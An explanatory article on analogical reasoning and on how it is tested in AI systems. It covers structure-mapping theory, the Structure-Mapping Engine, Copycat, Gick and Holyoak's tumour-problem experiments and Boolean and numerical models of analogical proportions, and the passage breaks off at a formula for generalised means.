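# Analogical reasoning and whether AI systems can do it on novel problems

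## What is reasoning by analogy?

Reasoning by analogy means applying what one knows about one situation to another because the two share a pattern of relations, even if their parts look nothing alike. Scientists use it to form hypotheses, and courts use it to extend past rulings to new cases. Psychologists regard analogy puzzles as some of the best measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. AI researchers use many of the same puzzles but disagree about the results, because a system that gets an analogy right may have worked out the shared pattern or may only have matched the problem to similar material from its training.

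For example, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere behaves like water in a bathtub. Emissions add carbon dioxide as the tap adds water, and removal takes it away as the drain does. The level rises while more comes in than goes out. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, take this comparison from John Sterman's group at MIT. They reason that because the level in a bath falls only when the drain takes away more than the tap supplies, the carbon dioxide level will fall only when removal exceeds emissions. If a cut leaves emissions above removal, the level will still rise, but more slowly.

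The bathtub is the *source* (psychologists often write "base"), the familiar situation we reason from, and the atmosphere is the *target*. The *mapping* pairs parts of the source with parts of the target, in this case the tub with the atmosphere, tap water with emissions, and the drain with removal. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguishes attributes from relations by the number of things involved. An *attribute* belongs to one thing, as in "x is large", while a *relation* links two or more, as in "x collides with y". The tub's whiteness is an attribute, and we don't carry it over to the atmosphere. The inference depends on a relation, which is that inflow exceeds outflow.

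*Surface similarity* is likeness in objects, words or attributes. Gentner and Smith give the example of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which look alike but work quite differently. Two things can share surface features, relations or both. A distant star with planets resembles our solar system in both ways. The hydrogen atom, in the old picture of an electron circling a nucleus, resembles the solar system in relations and little else, while a sunflower resembles the sun only in looks. Comparing the atom to the solar system is a *far analogy*, one whose source and target share relations but little surface similarity. Gentner treats the difference between an analogy and a plain likeness as a matter of degree, and many everyday comparisons fall in between.

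### Proportions, situations and arguments

The shortest analogies have four terms, as in "a is to b as c is to d". Such a statement is called an *analogical proportion* and is usually written a:b::c:d. In Gentner's example 3:6::2:4, the second number of each pair is twice the first. The proportion 3:6::200:400 is just as good, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Tests usually leave the last term blank. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes a 1973 study by Rumelhart and Abrahamsen in which people given "horse is to donkey as wolf is to" would choose "fox", because fox has roughly the same position relative to wolf as donkey has relative to horse. Mathematical treatments of proportions include postulates about which rearrangements of the terms are legitimate.

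Comparisons between whole situations are harder because the solver has to work out which parts correspond. For example, someone who hears that a colleague is locking the barn door after the horse has gone has to identify the precaution that the colleague took too late and the damage it should have prevented. Psychologists turned to such comparisons in the 1980s. According to the most influential account, Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people make them by lining up the relations that the two situations share.

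An argument by analogy uses a comparison to support a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has a further feature Q; therefore T has Q too, or something like it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S-shape, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might also dull pain as morphine does, and trials on animals and eventually on people confirmed this. The philosopher Thomas Reid used the same form in 1785 for a weaker argument, that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

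Some AI research uses a weaker definition of analogical reasoning. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a theoretical paper on the network design behind most language models, defines an analogical argument as the inference that two entities with certain properties in common probably share another. The paper presents this definition as consistent with Gentner's theory. But shared attributes would satisfy the definition as well as shared relations, so a network could meet it by grouping similar things, without matching relations as the analogy between the solar system and an atom requires.

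### Analogy, deduction and generalisation

Reasoning by analogy can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, which valid deduction never does. For example, the water in a bathtub and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere both depend on the balance between what enters and what leaves. But bathwater responds to the tap within minutes, while atmospheric carbon dioxide takes decades to respond to a change in emissions, so anyone who assumed the two also change at the same speed would be wrong.

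Philosophers have tried to make the conclusion of an analogy certain by adding a premise. Suppose that year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together determine what a used car is worth to a given buyer. If two cars match on all of these and the first is worth $5,000, the second must be too. The first car is still needed, because the rule alone doesn't give a price. But such rules are seldom available. Schaumann had no list of everything that influences a drug's effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that justifying such a list would be at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

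Generalising from many cases is stronger the more cases there are, so seeing a thousand white swans makes it more likely that the next swan will be white. An analogy can start from a single source and need not rely on a general law. John Stuart Mill still tried to treat analogy as a kind of sampling. He reasoned that if A and B share nine out of ten known properties, B has a nine-in-ten chance of sharing any further property of A. This calculation depends on how one counts properties, and there is no settled way to count them. People who argue by analogy also choose which similarities to mention, so the sample is hardly random.

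Counting relations instead of attributes does not solve the problem either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Both relations hold between a thing and itself, both hold in either direction, and if either links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do, because of what we know about swans and lines. No one has formulated a general rule that could replace this knowledge, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is not even a plausible candidate. Anyone who writes an analogy test therefore has to base the answer key on what people find natural, because the answers cannot be proved correct.

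### Neural networks and language models

The argument about machines concerns *neural networks*, programs that turn numbers into other numbers through many simple arithmetic steps. The result of each step depends on adjustable values called *parameters*. Developers set these values by *training* the network, which means running it on examples, called *training data*, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors.

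A *language model* is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. These pieces, called *tokens*, can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which might become "un", "believe" and "able". Much of the debate about analogy began with OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies without direct training.

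The network turns each token into a *vector embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Training tends to put words with similar uses near one another. It can also make differences line up, so that the step from "dog" to "puppy" is close to the step from "cat" to "kitten", and simple arithmetic completes the proportion. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) left word proportions out of their experiments for roughly this reason, writing that language models solve them easily, probably because of the embeddings.

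The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them. Part of the revision is *attention*, in which the network computes weights for each position in the text that add up to one, then mixes in information from the other positions in those proportions. When a model has to continue "abcd becomes abce, ijkl becomes", attention makes the earlier letters available at the point where the answer starts.

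A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further to work through a problem before it answers, typically, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, by breaking the problem into smaller steps. Two older studies tested models that answer at once. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, capped every model's answer at ten tokens, which leaves no room for written steps, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately excluded reasoning models.

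### What counts as novel

Webb and colleagues counted a problem as *novel* if the model had no direct training on the task. They wrote new puzzles, three-by-three grids of digits that follow the rules of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of geometric shapes. Neither the students nor the model could have seen these items before. This guards against memorised answers, but a new puzzle can still be of a very familiar type.

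Lewis and Mitchell used a stricter test, called a *counterfactual task*. They kept the abstract rule of each puzzle but changed the rest to be less like what was probably in a model's training data. A solver that uses the rule should do about as well on these variants as on the originals, while one that relies on resemblance to its training data should do much worse. Reasoning is *robust* in this sense if accuracy does not fall substantially between the originals and the variants. Lewis and Mitchell also gave both versions to people, since the variants might simply be harder for everyone.

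The easiest part of an analogy problem to change is its materials. If `a b` becomes `a c`, then `g h` becomes `g i`, because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Stevenson and colleagues posed the same puzzle with an ordered list of keyboard symbols in place of the alphabet: `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. In that list `* @` becomes `* %`, so `~ $` should become `~ {`. The rule is the same, but years of practice with the alphabet don't help.

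A new format changes how a problem is presented but keeps its rule. The empty cell in the digit grids had always been at the bottom right, and Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same coloured-grid puzzles both as pictures and as tables of integers.

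A new domain is a bigger change, because the rule must apply to a different kind of thing. Webb and colleagues showed GPT-3 that `a b c` becomes `a b d` and then asked about "cold cool warm". The natural answer is "cold cool hot", with the next step in temperature replacing the next letter of the alphabet. The move from bathtubs to the atmosphere is bigger still. A system could handle an unfamiliar alphabet but fail to apply a rule in a new domain, or the reverse, so a claim that it handles novel problems is hard to interpret without knowing what was new about them.

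Machine-learning researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it differs in kind from the training examples. Developers seldom publish the full training data of a large model, so outsiders can usually say only that a variant of a problem is unlikely to resemble it. A variant that was new when published may also end up in the training data of later models. A model that fails on problems that use a symbol alphabet may lack the rule, or it may have lost track of the symbols. To distinguish these explanations, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models separately which symbol comes before or after another. GPT-4 scored 100 per cent on the symbol lists, so any trouble it had with analogies in those lists did not come from ignorance of the order.

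### Why a right answer is not enough

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, the score on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. Either can occur without the other. Someone may find the intended rule of a grid puzzle but draw the grid incorrectly, and a correct grid may come from a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend.

A correct answer to an analogy problem doesn't always show how the solver reached it. Suppose `abc` changes to `abd`, and the solver has to change `pqrs` in the same way. Most people answer `pqrt`, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but `pqrd` is also defensible, on the literal rule that the last letter becomes d. The two rules give different answers here, so the answer is some evidence of which rule the solver used. If the target string had ended in c, both rules would have produced a d, and a correct answer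 would not have been evidence for either. Word analogies raise the same difficulty. Young children who have to complete "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to" sometimes say "egg", going by association instead of by the relation. The right answer is "chicken coop", but most people also associate coops with chickens, so a solver could reach it without considering the dog and doghouse.

A *shortcut* is a pattern that yields right answers without the ability being tested, and it can be elaborate. In one of the puzzles that Beger and colleagues used, the input is a line of coloured cells and the output is the colour of the middle cell. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, produced the right output, but its stated rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest. The values were numbers that stood for the colours, and the puzzle's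 designers had meant them to be arbitrary. Beger and colleagues classed the rule as correct but unintended because it fits the demonstrations. Renumbering the colours could make the rule fail, even though the right output would still be the colour of the middle cell.

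## How is one situation mapped onto another?

Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into stages, and a solver can fail at any of them. The stages are easy to see in a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker, which was used in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong enough ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way there. A weaker ray would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

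Before they saw this problem, many of the participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general divides his army and sends a small group down each road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time. The doctor can similarly aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives the full dose.

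*Retrieval* means remembering the fortress story while thinking about the tumour. Mapping pairs the fortress with the tumour, the army with the rays and the general with the doctor. The solver can then substitute the matching parts into a statement from the source, turning "the general divides the army" into "the doctor divides the rays". Such inferences can be wrong, so the solver has to check them. Gentner wrote in 2025 that an inference must not contradict what the solver already knows about the target, and that it should serve the solver's goal if there is one. Rays don't split up as soldiers do, for instance, so the doctor may need several machines. Finally, the solver may keep the shared pattern as a *schema*, or general rule: if full force along one route would do harm, send small forces along many routes to the same point.

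### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner's structure-mapping theory is mainly about the mapping stage. The psychologist Amos Tversky had earlier explained similarity by weighing the features two things share against those they don't. In 1983 Gentner accepted this account for ordinary similarity but argued that it fails for analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. The analogy is equally good whether or not they have the same shape, size or colour.

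The theory puts two constraints on a mapping. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each part of the source pairs with at most one part of the target, and vice versa. If the sun corresponds to the nucleus, it can't also correspond to the electron. *Parallel connectivity* means that when two relations correspond, the things they link must also correspond, in the same roles. Donvito and Lieto (2026) write this as a rule in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*: if R(x₁, x₂) maps to R′(y₁, y₂), then x₁ maps to y₁ and x₂ maps to y₂. So if "the planet revolves around the sun" corresponds to "the electron revolves around the nucleus", the planet must correspond to the electron and the sun to the nucleus.

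Many mappings satisfy both constraints, but people carry over only some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet people who compare the atom to the solar system conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, not that it is hotter. Gentner explains this by *systematicity*, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Some relations, such as "attracts", link objects, while *higher-order relations*, such as "causes", link whole statements. A relation is more likely to carry over if higher-order relations tie it to others that also carry over.

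In the solar system, four relations form such a system: the distance between the sun and a planet, the attraction between them, the fact that the planet revolves around the sun, and the fact that the sun is more massive. Gentner expresses the connections as equations:

F = Gm₁m₂/R² = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂

F is the force between the sun and the planet, G is the gravitational constant, R is the distance between them, m₁ and m₂ are their respective masses, and a₁ and a₂ are their respective accelerations. The force is equally strong on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet circles the sun. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet. The atom's equations have the same form, except that the force depends on electric charges instead of masses. Temperature appears in neither set of equations. Gentner assumes that people don't need to know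 the equations, and that even a vague sense that force, mass and motion are related is enough.

Systematicity depends only on how statements connect, not on their subject matter. Gentner's early evidence for the theory came from asking people to explain comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb". They mostly described relations, but used more attributes when describing the objects separately. They also judged a comparison more apt when they had found more relations in it. In 1985, Holyoak proposed a rival account in which the solver's goals guide the mapping from the start. In Gentner's theory, goals matter only before and after the mapping.

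### The Structure-Mapping Engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) presents a program, usually called SME, that implements the theory. SME takes two written descriptions and looks for the best mapping between them. The descriptions of the solar system and the atom, slightly simplified, were as follows.

| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
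| REVOLVE(planet, sun) | REVOLVE(electron, nucleus) |
| GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)) | GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron)) |
| GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet)) | |
| CAUSE(gravity, ATTRACTS(sun, planet)) | CAUSE(opposite charges, ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)) |
| CAUSE(greater mass AND attraction, REVOLVE(planet, sun)) | |

The program starts with *local matches*, which are possible pairs considered one at a time. Two relations can pair only if they have the same name, so REVOLVE can pair only with REVOLVE. Quantities can pair even if their names differ, as MASS and TEMPERATURE do. The atom's one GREATER statement therefore has two possible partners, the difference in mass and the difference in temperature. Each pair of relations also suggests pairs of objects. For example, the two ATTRACTS statements suggest pairing the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.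 The program discards a match if the things inside it don't match. It therefore discards the match between the CAUSE statements, which share a name, because gravity has no partner in the atom's description.

Next the program merges local matches into the largest sets that satisfy one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity. The atom's difference in mass can correspond to only one thing, so its two possible partners end up in different sets. Each finished set is a complete mapping. In the worst case, the number of combinations to check grows factorially with the size of the descriptions. This happens when a description repeats the same relation many times without connecting the statements, so connected descriptions make mapping faster as well as more informative.

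The program scores each mapping by adding up the support for its local matches. A match between two relations with the same name gets 0.5 for the shared name, and every match passes 80 per cent of its support down to the matches inside it. Objects that take part in many connected relations therefore collect the most support. Falkenhainer and colleagues compared water flowing from a beaker through a pipe to a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee along a metal bar to an ice cube. The match between the beaker and the coffee scored 0.93 because several relations supported it, while the match between the pipe and the bar scored 0.63 because only the flow relation did.

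SME found three mappings between the solar system and the atom. The standard one scored highest, at 6.03. It matched the sun to the nucleus, the planet to the electron, and the difference in mass between the sun and planet to that between the nucleus and electron. The second paired the same objects but matched the sun's higher temperature to the nucleus's greater mass. It scored 4.04, largely because nothing in the description of the solar system connects temperature to attraction or revolution. The third matched the sun's mass to the electron's mass and scored 1.87.

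SME can also use each mapping to produce *candidate inferences* about the target. It finds source statements that connect to the matched material but have no counterpart in the target, and rewrites them with the target's objects. For example, it fills the empty right-hand cell in the table's last row with the claim that the nucleus's greater mass, together with the attraction, causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus. SME contains no information about physics, so it can't check whether this claim is true. Other programs or people have to check it.

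Requiring relations to share a name greatly reduces the number of mappings. Under the normal rules, the comparison of water and heat gave 14 local matches and three mappings. When Falkenhainer and colleagues let any relation match any other, the program produced 74 local matches and 26 mappings, four of which tied for first place. Two of them contained the right answer together with some nonsense, such as matching the beaker's diameter to the fact that coffee is a liquid. The other two matched the difference in the containers' diameters to the difference in temperature.

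### Copycat and the argument over descriptions

In the late 1980s Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that solves only letter-string puzzles and works out its description of each puzzle while solving it. Mitchell later co-wrote the altered-alphabet tests of language models. Copycat has a built-in network of concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite", and a workspace for the strings. Many small pieces of code, called *codelets*, act on the workspace, and chance partly determines which one runs next. One codelet might record that b follows a, and another might group three letters together or break up an existing group. When codelets find examples of a concept, the concept becomes more active in the network, which makes codelets that look for more examples likelier to run. The description and the mapping therefore develop together.

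Suppose abc changes to abd, and xyz has to change in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but z has no successor. Someone who treats the alphabet as a circle would answer xya. Hofstadter and Mitchell's program Copycat can't, because they left out any link from z back to a. The literal rule that the last letter becomes d gives xyd. A less obvious answer comes from noticing that abc starts with the first letter of the alphabet and xyz ends with the last. If a corresponds to z, the two strings are mirror images, so the rightmost letter of one corresponds to the leftmost letter of the other, and "successor" corresponds to "predecessor". Then x changes to its predecessor, w, and the answer is wyz. A solver who switches sides but keeps "successor" gets yyz.

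Hofstadter considered wyz the most elegant of these answers. To reach it, a solver has to see xyz in a new way and consider each letter's position in the alphabet, which seemed irrelevant until the first rule failed.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected that SME never has to choose how to describe a situation, because people give it finished descriptions. Those people had picked a handful of relevant statements from everything known about the solar system, and the only obvious distraction they left in was the temperature difference. They also had to use the same words for both domains, or the program would have found no matches. On this view, choosing the description is most of the work of finding an analogy, and the intelligence in SME's results comes from whoever wrote the input. Likewise, a description of the letter puzzle that mentioned that a is the first letter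 and z the last would give away most of the answer, wyz.

Whether the fortress story matches the ray problem depends on how the two are described. Gick and Holyoak noticed that sending the whole army down one road would destroy the army, whereas sending a strong ray through the body would destroy the tissue. The army suffers the damage but the ray inflicts it, so at this level of detail their roles don't match and parallel connectivity fails. The match works if we say only that the full force can't travel by a single route. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level of description may be the one at which the two situations correspond most closely. But it is hard to see how a solver could choose that level before starting to compare them, which favours Copycat's approach.

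Falkenhainer and colleagues, who designed SME, had taken some precautions before the objection appeared. They used fixed sets of matching rules and a standard vocabulary for all their psychological simulations, and they tried descriptions that other programs had generated. SME produced fewer spurious mappings between water and heat with complex descriptions from the physics program GIZMO than with many of the handwritten ones. Another program, PHINEAS, used SME to explain why a hot horseshoe cools in water. It had a theory of water flow but none of heat flow, and the theory it derived by analogy included a placeholder for the heat counterpart of a pipe. PHINEAS then searched its stored information about paths and inferred that heat probably travels through physical contact.

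Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues answered the objection in 1998. They argued that mapping is a separate process that works the same way whatever the subject, and that programs like Copycat are narrow. Copycat's concepts are also hand-coded and apply only to letter strings. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) maintain that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across a surprisingly wide range of tasks, even though comparing images is much faster than reasoning through an analogy in a debate. This is still disputed, and Holyoak, among others, argues that analogies about causes need their own processes.

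The reply counters the charge that SME succeeds only on descriptions tailored to each example. It is weaker against the broader objection, since people also wrote the vocabulary that GIZMO and PHINEAS use. Neither SME nor Copycat had to learn what "greater" or "successor" means. Neural networks form their own internal descriptions during training, so the complaint about hand-coding applies much less to them, but it is much harder to tell which relations they represent.

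### The radiation-problem experiments

Gick and Holyoak tested whether people could use the fortress story to solve the tumour problem, and whether they would think of doing so. The answers were very different. The table gives the share of people who proposed rays converging from different directions, including those who gave only part of the solution.

| What people received | Number of people | Found the solution |
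|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story to refer to, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Parade story to refer to, with a hint to use it | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story memorised along with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story memorised along with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story memorised alone, before any hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

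The fourth and fifth rows are the clearest evidence that retrieval was the problem. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling an average of 33.5 and 32.1 of its 43 statements. The hint said only that one of the stories might help, without naming the story or explaining how it applied. Yet 11 of the 12 people who got the hint found the solution, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the story. The groups were small, but the difference is very large. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

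Gick and Holyoak tested whether people notice the connection more easily when they are already stuck on the problem. They gave 20 people ten minutes with the tumour problem before showing them the fortress story. Only 35 per cent found the solution straight after the story, and another 30 per cent found it after a hint. In a comparison group of ten who read an unrelated story instead, one person had solved the problem beforehand and nobody solved it afterwards, so the break alone didn't help.

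Mapping was easier than retrieval but far from automatic. About a quarter of the people who memorised only the fortress story never found the solution, even with the hint. The parade story helped less than the fortress story, even though the general divides his army among the roads in the same way. His aim in the parade story is to put on a parade that the whole country can see. Mapping must therefore depend on the match between the problems as well as the match between the solutions, which is one reason it can fail.

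Even so, some people may have done only part of the mapping. In another of the experiments, in which participants thought aloud, one person first considered giving several weak treatments but doubted that they would affect the tumour. When the experimenter suggested going back to the story, this participant noted that the general had divided his army and immediately added the missing idea, that the weak rays should come from many directions. The recording contains no sign that this person compared the two problems first. A correct answer here shows only that someone carried the key relation across, not that they worked out all the correspondences.

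People seem to miss analogies they are able to use largely because surface similarity drives memory. Falkenhainer and colleagues describe experiments with a story about a hawk that gives some of her feathers to a hunter, who then promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In one later story, a small country sells computers to a hostile neighbour, which promises never to attack again. In another, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who shoots her anyway. People remembered the hawk story more often when the new story only resembled it on the surface, as the eagle story does, but they judged true analogies, such as the story of the two countries, to be sounder. SME reproduced both patterns, using a different set of rules for each. Its analogy rules scored the countries above the eagle, 22.4 to 16.8, while its appearance rules scored the eagle higher, 7.7 to 6.4. The appearance result is weaker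 evidence about memory, because the researchers chose which stories to compare and SME didn't have to search for anything.

Critics replied that memorising stories in a laboratory is artificial, and that people produce plenty of analogies when they want to persuade someone. But people in studies of persuasion might be inventing analogies rather than remembering them. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that dealt with this by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a point about a new situation that was analogous to a scene in one of the films. When the situation also resembled the scene on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't. Experts are better at remembering cases that share only relations with a new problem, perhaps because they have schemas for their subject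 and names for those schemas.

Most tests of analogy skip the retrieval stage. The letter-string puzzles that researchers give to language models, for example, present the source and the target side by side. A high score is therefore evidence about mapping, but it is little evidence of whether a model would think of a useful source on its own.

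## What does "a is to b as c is to d" mean formally?

Four-term analogies are short enough to define exactly, and most definitions borrow the rules that numbers obey. The statement 2:4::6:8 is an *arithmetic proportion*, because the two differences are equal (2 − 4 = 6 − 8). The statement 1:2::4:8 is a *geometric proportion*, because the two ratios are equal (1/2 = 4/8). Prade and Richard (2026), in *From Numerical Proportions to Analogical Proportions Between Probabilities*, trace the parallel between analogies and numerical proportions back to Aristotle. They list three postulates for analogical proportions of every kind:

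- *Reflexivity*: a:b::a:b is always true.
- *Symmetry*: the two pairs can change places, so a:b::c:d implies c:d::a:b.
- *Central permutation*: the two middle terms can change places, so a:b::c:d implies a:c::b:d.

Arithmetic and geometric proportions satisfy all three. For example, swapping the middle terms of the arithmetic proportion 2:4::6:8 gives 2:6::4:8, where both differences are −4. Swapping the middle terms of the geometric proportion 1:2::4:8 gives 1:4::2:8, where both ratios are 1/4.

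Applying symmetry and central permutation repeatedly to one proportion gives eight valid orderings of its four terms, out of 24 possible. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021), which tests whether language models can identify word analogies, assumes this. In one of its scoring methods, the eight valid orderings raise a candidate answer's score and the other 16 lower it.

Reflexivity and symmetry are hard to dispute, but central permutation doesn't always suit ordinary language. It works for "dog is to puppy as cat is to kitten", which becomes "dog is to cat as puppy is to kitten". But suppose Mary and Ann are sisters, Mary is John's mother, and Ann is Peter's mother. Then Mary is to John as Ann is to Peter, but central permutation gives "Mary is to Ann as John is to Peter", which equates sisters with cousins.

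Swapping the middle terms also changes the meaning of far analogies. "The sun is to a planet as the nucleus is to an electron" compares relations inside two systems, such as attraction. After the swap it becomes "the sun is to the nucleus as a planet is to an electron", and only the mapping itself links the sun to the nucleus. *Solving morphological analogies* (2023), which is about the forms of words, calls postulates of this kind reasonable for words but open to criticism in other domains.

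The three postulates also exclude very little, since a definition that accepted any four items would satisfy them all. Some researchers therefore add a fourth postulate, that if a:b::a:x, then x must be b. *Proportional Analogies on Probability Distributions via Bayesian Updating* (2026) calls this *determinism*.

### Zeros and ones

The simplest case is a single yes-or-no attribute, where an item gets 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Four items can form 16 patterns. Reflexivity makes 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010 valid, and central permutation then turns 0101 into 0011 and 1010 into 1100. The *minimal model*, which Laurent Miclet and Henri Prade proposed in 2009, accepts these six patterns and no others. In logical notation it is

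a:b::c:d = [(a ∧ ¬b) ≡ (c ∧ ¬d)] ∧ [(¬a ∧ b) ≡ (¬c ∧ d)]

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ≡ means that both sides are true or both are false. So if the attribute disappears between a and b, it must also disappear between c and d, and if it appears in one pair, it must appear in the other. For zeros and ones, this is the same as a − b = c − d.

S. Klein proposed a looser model, (a ≡ b) ≡ (c ≡ d), in the early 1980s. It requires only that c and d agree if a and b agree, and differ if a and b differ. It therefore also allows the patterns 0110 and 1001.

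| Patterns (a, b, c, d) | Minimal model | Klein's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1111 | valid | valid |
| 0011, 1100 | valid | valid |
| 0101, 1010 | valid | valid |
| 0110, 1001 | invalid | valid |
| the eight patterns with one or three 1s | invalid | invalid |

Klein's model accepts exactly the patterns with an even number of 1s, so it amounts to an arithmetic proportion modulo 2. Both models satisfy determinism and the three postulates. No other model does, because determinism rules out every pattern with an odd number of 1s, and symmetry requires a model to accept both 0110 and 1001 or neither. The postulates don't determine which of the two models is right.

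Miclet and Prade rejected 0110 and 1001 because the change from a to b is the reverse of the change from c to d. Antić (2021), in *Boolean Proportions*, finds this counter-intuitive, since 0 is the negation of 1 just as 1 is the negation of 0. Everyday examples support both views. "Black is to white as white is to black" sounds fine, because "opposite of" works in both directions. But Klein's model would also accept "dog is to puppy as kitten is to cat", because it checks only whether the animals in each pair differ in age, not which is older.

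### Solving for the missing term

An *analogical equation* has one unknown term, as in a:b::c:x. In the minimal model it has a solution only if a equals b or a equals c. If a equals b, nothing changes within the first pair, so x equals c. If a equals c, the two pairs start from the same value, so x equals b. The equations 0:1::1:x and 1:0::0:x therefore have no solution, since x would have to be 2 in the first and −1 in the second to make the differences equal. Cunha, Lepage and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Analogical Inference from Boolean to Continuous Domains*, note that Klein's formula gives solutions to both, 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

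Real items have many attributes. The usual approach is to describe each item as a *vector*, here a list of attribute values, and to require a valid proportion for every attribute separately. Take the equation dog:puppy::cat:x with three attributes:

| | Mammal | Canine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (a) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| puppy (b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cat (c) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In "dog is to puppy as cat is to x", the dog and the puppy are both mammals and both canine, so x matches the cat in being a mammal but not canine. The dog and the cat are both adults, so x matches the puppy in not being an adult. A kitten fits this description. *Some Recent Advances in Reasoning Based on Analogical Proportions* (Bounhas, Prade and Richard, 2022) shows that every proportion in the minimal model breaks down into attributes common to all four items, attributes that distinguish one pair from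 the other, and attributes that change in the same way within each pair.

This procedure works from attributes alone and doesn't need relations in Gentner's sense. The "relation" between a dog and a puppy is just the list of attributes on which they differ. The result depends on which attributes someone has chosen. Suppose we add "weighs over 10 kilograms", which is true of a large dog but not of its puppy or of an ordinary cat. The equation for that attribute is 1:0::0:x, which has no solution, so the whole equation has none either, even though a kitten is still the obvious answer. This is a small version of the objection to SME that whoever writes the description has already solved much of the problem.

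*Analogical dissimilarity* makes the definition less brittle by measuring how far four items are from a proportion. Miclet, Bayoudh and Delhay (2008), in *Analogical Dissimilarity*, introduced it to capture the idea that a is to b *almost* as c is to d. For a single attribute, a common formula is

AD(a, b, c, d) = |(b − a) − (d − c)|

For zeros and ones, the score is the smallest number of values you must flip to reach a valid pattern in the minimal model. The kitten's weight gives the pattern 1000, which scores |(0 − 1) − (0 − 0)| = 1. The scores for all four attributes also add up to 1, so dog, puppy, cat and kitten are one flip away from a perfect proportion. The eight patterns with an odd number of 1s all score 1. The patterns 0110 and 1001 score 2, the maximum, although Klein's model counts them as perfect proportions.

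### Categories and positive numbers

Some attributes, such as colour or occupation, have several possible values in no particular order. The minimal model extends to them by allowing three patterns: all four values the same (s, s, s, s), the same value within each pair (s, s, t, t), or the same change in both pairs (s, t, s, t). So red:blue::red:x has the solution blue, but red:blue::green:x has no solution, because an unordered list of colours doesn't define a relation between red and blue that we could apply to green.

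When abc changes to abd and pqrs changes to pqrt, c is to d as s is to t. This proportion does not hold under a definition that ignores alphabetical order, because all four letters are different. If we number the letters by their place in the alphabet, it becomes the ordinary arithmetic proportion 3:4::19:20.

With numbers, the difficulty is that there is more than one kind of proportion. A proportion with a repeated middle term defines an average: the solution of 2:m::m:8 is 5, the arithmetic mean, if differences must match, and 4, the geometric mean, if ratios must match. Lepage and Couceiro (2024), in *Any four real numbers are on all fours with analogy*, use this connection to put both kinds into one family. The *generalised mean* of two positive numbers x and y in power p is

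Mₚ(x, y) = ((xᵖ + yᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

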